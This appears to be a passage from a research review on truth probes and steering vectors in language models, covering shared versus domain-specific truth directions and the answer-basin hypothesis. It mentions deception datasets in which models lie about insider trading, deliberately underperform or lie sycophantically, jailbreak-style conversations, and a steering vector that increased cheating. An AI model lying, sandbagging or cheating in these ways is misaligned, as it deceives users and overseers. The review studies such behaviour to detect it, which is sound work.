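Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the case most forcefully in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets on general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and trained a separate probe for each dataset to predict whether the model's answer was right. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exceptions were probes for similar tasks, such as two sets of trivia questions, whose probes had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Probes tended to work on each other's tasks only when their directions were similar. The results were much the same for Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

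"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for this. The activations have 3,584 entries, so unrelated random directions would have cosines of about 0.02. Even if the activations vary in only about 100 dimensions, those cosines would be about 0.1. In the decomposition above, a cosine of 0.3 between two directions of equal length means the shared part makes up 30 per cent of their squared length, three times the share in the worked example.

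Azizian and colleagues also came close to the held-out test, with tasks in place of propositions. They took the probes θ₁ to θ₆ from six tasks and looked for the best probe for the seventh of the form

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

The result was worse than a probe trained freely on the seventh task, and they conclude that the new task's direction lies outside the space spanned by the others. This is evidence against a single shared direction, and against a shared subspace small enough for six tasks to cover, but the directions could still have a part in common. In the worked example, the directions share g, yet the best combination of six source directions has a cosine of only 0.20 with a new item's direction.

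Cosines can also be low when there is no difference between items at all. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes steering vectors that researchers trained directly, for instance to make a made-up function name stand for an operation such as dividing by four. Training again for the same function with a different random seed gave vectors with low cosines to one another. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares vectors built from three datasets in Gemma-3 12B. Those from two of the datasets, and one built from all three together, had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another. The vector from the third dataset aligned with none of these but still worked on one of the other two datasets. (That vector came from layer 3, a very early one, so its cosines with the others may mean little.)

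### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are right, because a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in several domains, and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so its failure on other domains does not show that the model lacks a general direction.

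Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and ten domains. Five consist of statements that are true or false in different ways:

- by definition ("A triangle has three sides")
- as empirical fact
- as a matter of logic
- within a fictional world ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- as a judgment of whether an action is wrong

Three more domains come from earlier work on deception, in which models lied about insider trading, deliberately underperformed, or lied while playing a role. The researchers built the other two themselves. For sycophantic lying, they recorded the model's answers to science questions, asked again after adding a biography of an expert who favoured a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched. In the expectation-inverted set, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts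 as the lie.

Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four but did little better than chance on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. But one probe trained on all ten domains did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

The team devised a procedure called stratified INLP to isolate directions that differ in how generally they apply. It is named after iterative nullspace projection, an existing method for removing information from activations.

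1. Train a probe on all the domains together and scale its weights to a vector v of length one.
2. Remove that direction from every activation by replacing a with a − (v · a)v.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones. The team extracted five general directions in this way.
4. Do the same with groups of related domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional statements, to find and remove directions that only these share.
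5. For each domain separately, train probes on its own data and remove their directions in turn, which gives four domain-specific directions.

The first general direction classified between 85 per cent (logic) and 100 per cent (insider trading) of items correctly, and the next few were also accurate in every domain. Most of the directions from the last step were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. The team removed 14 directions before that step according to the main text, but 21 or 22 according to the appendix.

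In a separate experiment, Ying and colleagues looked for truth directions shared by some domains but not all. They used LEACE, a method that changes activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from reading a chosen label. They erased truth in one of the five statement domains, then retrained probes on the others. The new probes were still perfect in their own domains and at chance on the erased one, but they now worked in only some of the remaining domains. Different domains therefore seem to share different sets of directions. When the researchers fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, it gave most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains, such as one shared by ethical, definitional and logical truth.

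The domain-specific directions are the least certain part of this account. The procedure removes everything the domains have in common before extracting these directions, so they are bound to be specific, but they may not represent truth. A language model wrote most of the statements and their false counterparts, so a direction that works in only one domain may track some habit of wording there. Bürger and colleagues similarly found a leftover direction that worked only for cities.

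Ying and colleagues also explain why plain cosines predict transfer so poorly. They compare two probes with weights w_A and w_B by

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each dimension and together. This quantity accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in transfer between domains, against 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The result is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items, and a probe whose scores track those of a good probe will also sort the items well. But it does show how two probes can look unrelated and still read the same thing.

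Probes trained on two domains can agree about most natural texts even when a steering vector made from one domain pushes the other the wrong way. Suppose that activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and that the two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine between the weights is −0.8, but the correlation between the probes' scores is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, so the probes agree about most natural texts. However, adding the first probe's weights to an activation as a steering vector changes the second probe's score by 1 − 9 = −8.

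Steering had small effects in the team's own experiment. They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layer 15 along 14 domain-specific directions and one general direction. On 1,024 factual questions from a dataset they had not used to find the directions, they measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes multiply the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93, so they rarely change the model's answer.

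Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be enough to detect falsehoods but that reliable steering seems to need domain-specific ones. However, the specific directions may have steered better because many of them came from factual statements and were tested on factual questions. The test questions came from none of the domains used to find the directions, yet most of the specific directions helped. The most effective ones came from sets of plain factual statements, and the direction for sycophancy did more harm than the general one. The general direction may work less well on factual questions because it also covers lies told to please a user.

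Post-training also affects how well probes transfer between domains. The researchers tested transfer between sycophantic lies and factual, logical, definitional and fictional statements, measuring the chance that a probe ranks a random positive item above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). This chance was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama models, but 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B one. How well a direction generalizes therefore depends on the particular trained model, and results from a base model may not hold for its chat version.

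### Whether broader training data recovers a shared direction

Those who believe in a shared truth direction reply that the failures come from narrow training data. A probe trained on one dataset learns that dataset's cues along with truth, and training on many datasets makes the cues cancel. Liu and colleagues trained their universal hyperplane on 14 tasks, and it was about 70 per cent accurate on three others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that, in capable enough models, even probes trained only on simple statements generalise well to logical combinations of statements, short question answering and claims that depend on a given text. On this view, weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, so studies of them will find item dependence that stronger models do not have.

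The joint probe of Ying and colleagues seems to support the reply, but it saw examples from all ten domains in training. Such a probe can succeed with no shared part at all. Suppose that k domains have truth directions e₁ to e_k, each of length one and at right angles to the rest, and that truth in each domain affects the activation only along its own direction. The sum

w = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k

then separates true from false in every one of them. Scaled to length one and used for steering, it has 1/√k of the effect of each domain's own vector, or 32 per cent with ten domains. In a new domain it has no effect. Azizian and colleagues found something that fits this: training one probe on all seven of their tasks worked about as well as adding up seven separately trained probes. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the general directions may be sums of this kind, which would explain why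 they can be read but do not steer.

Only tests on domains that the probe has never seen can help settle the dispute, and their results conflict. Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on a seventh, and accuracy fell substantially whichever task was held out. A more flexible classifier, which could route different inputs to different small networks, did no better. But six tasks are few, and Liu and colleagues found that adding tasks kept improving their probe. Its 70 per cent accuracy on unseen domains is well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but well below what probes achieve on familiar data. This is hard to explain if tasks share either nothing or everything in how they represent belief, whereas a shared part with substantial task-specific parts would produce it. Nobody in this debate has shown that a steering vector from broader data works better on unseen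 domains.

### The effect of context

If directions depend on the item, they might also depend on the surrounding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* using pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis that the premise supports or contradicts. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" supports "The children are wet". The researchers trained truth probes on Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured how the probe readings for the hypothesis changed when they affirmed, negated, replaced or removed the premise.

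Both relevant premises and irrelevant text changed the probe's readings. In Llama 2 7B, a logistic-regression probe trained on school-science statements without premises gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone. An affirmed premise raised this to 0.78 for hypotheses it supported and lowered it to 0.24 for hypotheses it contradicted. Replacing the premise with random characters typically shifted the probability for an individual hypothesis about as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise shifted it about 90 per cent as much. Training the probe on items with premises roughly halved the effect of random characters relative to that of the real premise.

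The researchers then shifted Llama 2 13B's activations at the end of an affirmed premise towards "false" along a truth direction, in layers 8 to 14, and measured how probable the hypothesis was along the same direction. The size of the shift was the distance between the means for true and false statements. Supported hypotheses became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted ones became more probable. Because the researchers altered one sentence and measured another, steering did not change the probe's reading automatically, and the model itself must have carried the change from premise to hypothesis.

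Schouten and colleagues subtitled their paper "belief directions are context sensitive", but their results mostly show that context moves statements along a fixed direction. A probe's reading is w · a, where w is the direction and a is the activation. Context can change a, so that the same statement lands at a different point along w, much as a sensible reader revises a judgment on learning something relevant. Context can also change which w separates true from false, and only then does the direction depend on the item. The intervention is, if anything, evidence for a shared direction, since the same direction worked for premises and hypotheses across many science questions.

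*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports experiments that replayed conversations containing role play or attempts to break a model's safeguards. Readings along a factuality direction stayed roughly constant for general questions but inverted for questions about the subject of the conversation, so factual answers looked non-factual. This result is similarly ambiguous. The direction may have come to mean the opposite for those items, or it may have kept its meaning while the model took on the premises of the role play, much as the truth probes of Slocum and colleagues followed false facts planted in a prompt. If the model took on the premises, adding the truth vector would push it towards whatever counts as true in the conversation. A researcher who scored the answers by real-world facts would record those items as anti-steerable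 even though the direction had not changed.

A researcher can separate the two explanations by refitting the probe in each context and comparing the results. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, presenting the same statements either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts about cities, the probes from the two formats were almost at right angles. The difference remained when both formats ended with the same token, so punctuation did not cause it. This is better evidence that the direction itself changes. But it does not seem to change with every prompt, because probes from several differently worded instructions were very similar. The model may use one direction when reading a statement and another when judging it.

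The choice of layer can also make a belief direction appear to depend on the item. Poulis and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements sorted their negations almost perfectly backwards. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe sorted both correctly. The polarity-dependent direction that Bürger and colleagues described at layer 12 accounted for 38 per cent of the truth-related variance at layer 7, while the general direction accounted for only about 10 per cent. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general direction accounted for more in later layers. The two-dimensional truth subspace therefore appears to be a temporary stage in the computation, and a study of only an early layer would report two conflicting directions where a later layer has one.

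A probe could work on a new subject but fail on a similar task that required the model to keep count. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" ranked true statements about cities above false ones 96 per cent of the time, and almost always when the prompt asked for a judgment, so arithmetic and geography shared a direction. But a probe trained on whether exactly two of two cities lie in France scored 57 per cent when the list had five cities, against 82 per cent for a probe trained on five-city lists, even though both tasks were about the locations of cities. The tasks that failed all involved keeping count, and with three arithmetic operations even a probe trained on the task itself could do poorly. In such cases there may be no well-formed verdict at that point for any vector to change.

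For attributed beliefs, the evidence fits a shared subspace better than separate directions. Steele and colleagues found that the subspaces for stated and inferred beliefs were largely interchangeable. They saw an asymmetry between the two in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but not in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct.

### Directions for single beliefs

No published experiment appears to have fitted a separate truth direction to each proposition and applied it to the others. The claim that each proposition has its own direction is therefore inferred from evidence that directions depend on domain and context. This inference is weak, because directions could differ between biology and arithmetic but be the same for every statement within biology.

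The closest work to such an experiment concerns beliefs about the self. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied six core beliefs from cognitive therapy: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. These are closer to a persona's outlook than to a judgment about whether a statement is true. For each belief, they fine-tuned models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who holds that belief. They tested the models on a questionnaire in which each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief.

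The fine-tuning shifted the models' activations. In three models, the researchers estimated the direction of that shift for each belief from only 12 items, all of which asked for an immediate thought. They then added the direction to the original model and tested it on 60 other items, which asked about topics such as general rules for living, ways of coping and explanations of events. In Llama 3.1 8B, this moved choices towards the intended belief, and not just towards positive or negative replies, in seven of nine combinations of layer and strength. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, it did so in five of nine. The largest effects were 30 to 60 per cent of those of fine-tuning. A direction estimated from a dozen items can therefore shift answers to quite different questions towards the same belief, which would not happen if belief directions depended strictly on the item.

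The results also suggest that the beliefs share a common component and that each has a separate one. Across ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a reply's sign (positive or negative) explained 30 per cent of the variation in how fine-tuning changed the choices, and adding the specific belief raised this to 40 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trained belief accounted for 51.1 per cent of the choices that shared its sign, compared with 33.3 per cent under an even split. Removing the part of the weight change specific to that belief lowered the figure to 44.8 per cent, while removing the part specific to another belief of the same sign lowered it only to 49.9 per cent.

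Wu and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning made the model favour replies that suit the situation or just made replies of that kind more likely everywhere. They measured how likely each reply was after a neutral prompt and subtracted that from its score. With this correction, the effect of fine-tuning in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 percentage points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief over the others. Most of the original effect was therefore a preference for certain replies regardless of the question.

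## The case that steering moves answer preferences rather than the attribute

When Wu and colleagues controlled for how likely each reply was after a neutral prompt, most of the effect of their fine-tuning disappeared. Some of the effects of steering vectors may come from similar answer preferences. Suppose a researcher builds a truth vector by subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for right ones. If the two sets of answers also differ in their labels or in how probable the model found them, the vector will include those differences too. It will then work on items where truth and the other difference go together, and fail or backfire on other items, even if the model represents truth along a single direction.

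Questionnaires are especially prone to this problem. Many contain reverse-keyed items, where agreeing counts against the trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares 56 language models' scores on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. If t is the trait and b is a bias towards agreeing, the forward-keyed score is t + b and the reverse-keyed score is t − b, so the gap between them is twice the bias. The study attributes the models' apparent consistency to response bias rather than a latent trait. A vector that only made a model more inclined to agree would raise the measured trait on forward-keyed items and lower it on reverse-keyed items, which would count as anti-steerable.

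Work on truth has a similar problem. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the standard difference of means mostly captures whether a text is an answer. A contrastive version separated right from wrong answers better, but its accuracy was only 0.69, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, give the most general account of what such vectors might carry. A model can continue a question in countless ways, and many continuations give the same answer. "Paris", "It is Paris" and a long argument ending in Paris all count as one. The set of continuations that yield answer a is its answer basin, and the mass of the basin is their total probability:

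M(a) = Σ P(y | question), summed over every continuation y that yields a

Two answers can then be compared by the log ratio

R(a, b) = log [M(a) / M(b)]

For open questions, Yu and colleagues estimate the masses by sampling many continuations and counting the answers. For multiple-choice questions, they use the logits of the option letters and average over different orders of the options, which largely cancels any bias toward a particular letter. With two lettered options in a fixed order, R is the difference between the two logits, which is the score Tan and colleagues used to measure steerability.

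The hypothesis is that the model represents these masses along directions shared by all questions. At the last token of the question, one direction reflects how concentrated the mass is, measured by the sum of M(a)² over all answers. This sum is 1 when the model puts all the mass on one answer and 0.58 when it splits the mass 70 to 30. At the last token of an answer, another direction orders the question's possible answers by mass. Yu and colleagues therefore accept that shared directions exist but dispute the names researchers give them.

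They add a separate hypothesis about steering. Let v be a vector that points, on average, from less probable answers to more probable ones. If M′(a) is the mass of answer a after steering, its gain is

G(a) = log [M′(a) / M(a)]

If steering moves answer preferences, G(a) should exceed G(b) whenever M(a) exceeded M(b) before steering, so adding v amplifies the answer the model already favours. A vector computed from right-minus-wrong differences will have this effect if the model favoured the right answer in most of the training questions.

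### An example with two answers

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and steering multiplies R, the log ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's, by 1.5. If the right answer starts at 70 per cent, R is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Steering raises R to 1.27, which puts the right answer at 78 per cent. If the right answer starts at 30 per cent, R goes from −0.85 to −1.27, and the probability falls to 22 per cent. The table compares this with a vector that adds 0.42 to R on every question.

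| Right answer without steering (%) | Favoured answer amplified (%) | Constant push towards the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 78 | 78 |
| 30 | 22 | 40 |

A researcher who tested only the first question could not tell the two vectors apart. If eight in ten questions resemble the first and two resemble the second, amplification raises the average probability of the right answer from 62 to 67 per cent, even though it lowers that probability on questions like the second. Accuracy would not change, because amplification never changes which of the two answers is more probable.

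The hypothesis could also explain why so many items are anti-steerable. Suppose that the positive answer's activation minus the negative one's is w when the model favours the positive answer and −w when it favours the negative one. If the model favours the positive answer on a share f of the items, the difference of means is

v = f w − (1 − f) w = (2f − 1) w

If the model favours the positive answer on 70 per cent of items (f = 0.7), v is 0.4w. Steering with v works as intended on those items and has the opposite effect on the other 30 per cent. With f = 0.3, v points the other way, and steering again has the opposite effect on the minority of items. With f = 0.5, v is zero. The average effect across items is proportional to (2f − 1)², so it cannot be negative.

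This resembles the pattern that Tan, Braun and their colleagues measured. Averages were mostly positive, but about a third of items were anti-steerable, as were close to half in the least steerable datasets. When f is 0.7, the individual differences are also 2.5 times as long as their average, which is within the range that Braun reported. The resemblance gives the answer-preference account some support, but other accounts also predict differences that cancel. Tan and colleagues recorded every item's score at a multiplier of zero, so their data could test the account directly. If it is right, the anti-steerable items should be those on which the unsteered model's preference differs from its usual preference in that dataset.

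Starting preferences can matter even when steering doesn't amplify them. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that personality vectors shifted forced-choice answers, but that the effect disappeared when the system prompt described a character. Adding 2 to an answer's log-odds raises its probability from 50 to 88 per cent, but only from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent if the prompt already makes that answer very unlikely.

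### Tests on correctness, social bias and safety

Yu and colleagues tested the hypothesis in the base versions of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B and Gemma-3 4B and 12B. The main questions came from ARC-Challenge (school science), BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench. Before the model answered, a linear probe correctly predicted which of two questions would have the more concentrated answers in 63 to 78 per cent of cases, including on school mathematics problems.

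The more important experiments separated mass from correctness. The researchers trained two sets of probes to pick right answers, both on correctly labeled pairs of answers. The right answer had much more mass than the wrong one in the first set's training pairs, and much less in the second set's. As a baseline, they picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. On the same held-out questions, the first set of probes beat this baseline in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the second set did worse than the baseline in all twelve.

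They also trained probes only on wrong answers. The training data paired the most and least probable wrong answers to each of 100 questions, and the probes learned to score the more probable one higher. The table shows how these probes did on four-option ARC-Challenge questions.

| Model | Pairs of answers ordered correctly by mass (%) | Right answer scored highest (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
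| Qwen2.5-7B | 80 | 78 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 81 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 | 83 | 65 |

On SafetyBench, the probes beat the baseline by a smaller margin, 5 to 15 percentage points. A probe can thus find right answers without being trained on any, presumably because the model usually gives them the most probability mass. The baseline is rather weak because it scores each answer without showing the model the other options, while the probability masses come from prompts that list every option.

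These results are strong evidence against treating such a probe as a detector of correctness, but much weaker evidence against a belief direction, meaning one that tracks what the model itself judges to be true. The model finds some wrong answers more plausible than others, and a direction for plausibility would rank them in the same order as a direction for probability mass. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Belief and likelihood should differ when a model has a reason to give an answer it does not accept, such as an instruction to lie. In the role-play test of Bürger and colleagues, a truth direction separated most lies from honest replies, even though the model had written the lies itself and they were therefore presumably probable in context.

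Results on TruthfulQA, where models are often confidently wrong, are further evidence against this view. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that measures based on the model's output scored 0.44 to 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5, while probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. A probe that read the same output preference with its sign reversed could not score this high, because reversing a score of 0.44 gives only 0.56. However, the probes might have relied on cues specific to TruthfulQA, as Liu and colleagues found with their own probes. On three other, more ordinary question sets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true worked about as well as probing.

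The effect of mass was also weaker when a model worked out its own answers. Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solve school mathematics problems 128 times each. A probe trained on problems where the right answer was the most common picked a right solution for 79 per cent of the 188 test problems, and one trained on problems where a wrong answer was the most common did so for 71 per cent. If the second probe had learned only to prefer rare answers, it should have done badly wherever the samples disagreed and most were right. It seems to have learned something else that correlates with correctness, although problems on which every sample was right would inflate both figures.

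### The steering reversal

The evidence for amplification comes from one model, the 4B base version of Gemma-3. Yu and colleagues built one right-minus-wrong vector from 100 BBQ questions and another from 300 SafetyBench questions, all of which the model already tended to get right. They then steered the model on equal numbers of new questions where it favoured the right answer and where it favoured the wrong one. On both datasets, the answer the model already favoured gained more log-probability than the other, even when it was wrong. The vector and the labels were the same for both groups, so whether steering helped the right or the wrong answer more must have depended on the questions.

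This is the predicted reversal, but it does not show that the vector specifically carries answer mass. Anything that sharpened the model's answer distribution would have the same effect. For example, dividing all the logits by two-thirds multiplies every log ratio by 1.5, as in the two-answer example. Yu and colleagues do not report the effect of a random vector of the same length.

The training questions also confound correctness with mass, because the model favoured the right answer on all of them. A more informative vector would use equal numbers of questions where the model favoured the right answer and questions where it favoured the wrong one. The mass component should then cancel, as the polarity component did in the truth directions of Bürger and colleagues, and the remainder could be tested for an effect on correctness. Yu and colleagues computed a separate vector for each kind of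 question. In a two-dimensional projection, the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, so the mass component appears to be much larger than the correctness component.

They also found that pairs with a larger difference in mass had longer and more consistent activation differences. The directional agreement that Braun and colleagues found to predict steerability might therefore partly measure how strongly the model favors one answer to the training questions.

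### Logical rules the model already handled

A steering vector may only make the model favor one output label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) proposes checking for this by applying the vector to items the model already gets right. Yuan and Vlachos asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model almost always answered "entailment", so it was almost perfect on rules such as "Alice is a friend of Bob, so Bob is a friend of Alice" and never right about "Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice".

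The researchers computed a steering vector from the model's successes and failures and added it at layer 13 of 16. When they used it only on the rules the model failed, accuracy on those rules rose to 100 per cent. In what they call the cross-rule transfer test, they added the vector on 500 items whose correct label was "entailment". Accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, and 298 answers became false contradictions. A vector that had repaired the model's reasoning should not have lowered accuracy on these items.

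A constant added directly to the label's logit reproduced the vector's results, including identical accuracy on three other reasoning benchmarks. Adding the vector only at the final label token also produced the full effect, while adding it only during the model's written reasoning produced none. The explanation is straightforward if the remaining layers pass the vector on largely unchanged. With u_C and u_E as the output vectors for "contradiction" and "entailment", steering changes the difference between their logits by

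λ v · (u_C − u_E)

which is the same for every item, whatever the logic requires.

The paper is inconsistent about steering strength. According to the text, no strength restored the missing contradictions without ruining the entailments. But the table of strengths shows perfect accuracy on the full dataset at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength used in the test. If the table is right, a lower strength would have passed. Layer 13 of 16 is also closer to the output than the middle layers used in most steering studies, so little computation follows it. The only earlier layer that Yuan and Vlachos report is layer 2, where steering was weak and had many side effects.

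*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) makes a similar but broader claim, based on tests of 24 pairs of concepts. Difference-of-means vectors worked when a concept was aligned with the model's output tokens, but had no effect when the concept was present in the activations and not aligned with those tokens. The study measured success by the probability of one target token, which favours vectors that act directly on the output.

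Some vectors pass a test for label bias. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added vectors for various concepts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as it answered unrelated yes-or-no questions. The model mentioned the concepts more often but was no more likely to answer "yes".

### Remapping the output labels

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, changed which label stood for the right answer. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with function vectors, such as one for the past tense. The prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, 0 or 1, and the researchers measured how steering changed the score of label 0 minus that of label 1. Let g₀ be the change when label 0 is right and g₁ the change when label 1 is right. They split the effect into

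S = (g₀ − g₁) / 2 and T = (g₀ + g₁) / 2

S is positive when steering promotes the right answer, and T is nonzero when steering promotes one label regardless of which answer is right. In Qwen, S was −0.32 and T was −1.09 (g₀ = −1.41, g₁ = −0.77), so steering favoured label 1 under both assignments. In Llama, S was −0.25 and T was 0.23. Without steering, the models followed the assigned labels in 93 and 70 per cent of cases, so they could mostly do the task. Steering pushed both slightly towards the wrong answer.

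This rules out an abstract signal for "the correct answer", but function vectors were never meant to carry one. A vector for the past tense may promote past-tense words and have no useful effect when the required output is a label. Nor does it seem to be a plain logit shift like that of Yuan and Vlachos, because adding it after the last layer had almost no effect. (Shih and colleagues regard the set of comparisons that includes this result as inconclusive, because another condition in it missed its numerical tolerance.)

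In the same paper, one edit did change the state the model computed from. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each. They then altered the internal value of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, against about 2 per cent after random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. A bias towards a particular answer could not produce this, because the answer depended on a move that came after the edit.

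By contrast, the function vectors that worked were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between activations with and without proper examples of the task. When scaled down to that length, they had almost no effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked about as well as the right one. It had 67 per cent of the effect of a reference intervention, compared with 54 per cent for the right vector and 18 per cent for a random vector of the same length. In Llama, only the right vector worked.

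A comparison with a random vector alone would have made the Qwen vector look much more specific than it was. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) makes a general case for comparing a vector with one for a rival concept. Suppose that the first vector changes its own framework's score by s₁c₁ + β₁, where s₁ is its general strength, c₁ is the score's sensitivity to any such vector, and β₁ is the part specific to the framework. The rival vector changes the same score by s₂c₁. Subtracting the rival's effect leaves

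β₁ + (s₁ − s₂) c₁

which is close to β₁ if the two vectors are about equally strong. A random vector lacks the general component, so subtracting its effect leaves s₁c₁ in place and credits the framework with it.

### The model's judgment of its own answers

Truth probes also need to be tested on cases where the intended attribute and its most likely substitute disagree. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, did this for correctness and the model's own judgement of correctness. Four instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, answered each mathematics problem and each question about film actors eight times. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer per question and asked the model in a separate prompt whether each was correct. The important cases were right answers that the model labelled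 incorrect and wrong answers that it labelled correct.

Lu computed the difference of means between activations for right and wrong answers in one subject and applied it to these cases in the other. A correctness direction should score the rejected right answers higher. Instead, in all eight tests, a random endorsed wrong answer had a 57 to 87 per cent chance of scoring higher than a random rejected right one. Lu had recorded the activations before asking for a judgment, so the question could not have influenced them.

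To separate the two influences, Lu used the mean activations μ of the four groups of answers. One direction compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed:

½ [μ(right, endorsed) − μ(right, rejected) + μ(wrong, endorsed) − μ(wrong, rejected)]

The other compares right with wrong answers while holding the judgment fixed:

½ [μ(right, endorsed) − μ(wrong, endorsed) + μ(right, rejected) − μ(wrong, rejected)]

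In the conflicting cases from the other subject, the judgment direction ranked an endorsed answer above a rejected one 57 to 93 per cent of the time. The correctness direction ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 17 to 44 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. This may be because a yes-or-no judgment doesn't record how firmly a model endorses an answer. If models endorse right answers more firmly than wrong ones, the correctness direction will still contain some of their judgment, which in these cases favours the wrong answer.

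The two directions still differed after Lu removed whatever the answer's length and average log-probability could predict. The judgment signal therefore probably reflects more than how likely the answer was, although the Answer-Basin hypothesis might suggest it reflects only that. But Lu controlled for the probability of one wording of the answer, not its total probability across wordings. The sample consists of confident judgments on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so it does not show how common such conflicts are. Lu also did no steering.

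This is partly good news for research on belief, because a truth direction should follow the model's own verdict, and Lu's judgment direction did so across two very different subjects. Some of the task dependence that Azizian and colleagues found may therefore come from labelling answers by correctness, because the model's verdict matches correctness better on some tasks than on others. *Not One Belief* (2026) similarly reports that, in dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. To find out which quantity a probe follows, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends adding deceptive contexts to the training data when labelled examples exist, and varying which symbol stands for the right answer.

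### Emotion in free text

The Answer-Basin hypothesis fits multiple-choice questions best, because they come with a list of answers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended replies are harder to sort into basins, but one could sort them by tone. Suppose a model's replies to a prompt are neutral 60 per cent of the time, cheerful 25 per cent and angry 15 per cent. Amplifying the favoured answer, here the neutral tone, would make more of the replies neutral. Yet fixed vectors for different emotions can push the same prompts towards different tones, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues obtained the intended emotion in most free texts. The most common tone cannot have been the intended one every time, so amplification does not explain these results.

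One of their vectors did well on free text but almost never led the model to pick the right emotion from a list. A vector that only changed preferences among listed answers should have done the opposite. The preference experiment of Sofroniew and colleagues is also hard to explain by amplification, even though it involved a choice between two options. Amplification would have raised the scores of activities that already scored high and lowered the scores of those that scored low, with little change on average. The "blissful" vector clearly raised the average score of the steered activities, and the "hostile" vector lowered it.

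The looser view that an emotion vector mainly makes certain words more likely is more plausible for free text. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), moderate steering of Gemma 3 1B towards "evil" first produced loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad", and the model judging the texts wrongly counted them as evil. Some reported emotion effects could be inflated this way. But word preferences can hardly explain why the "desperate" vector increased cheating even when the model's reasoning contained no emotional language.

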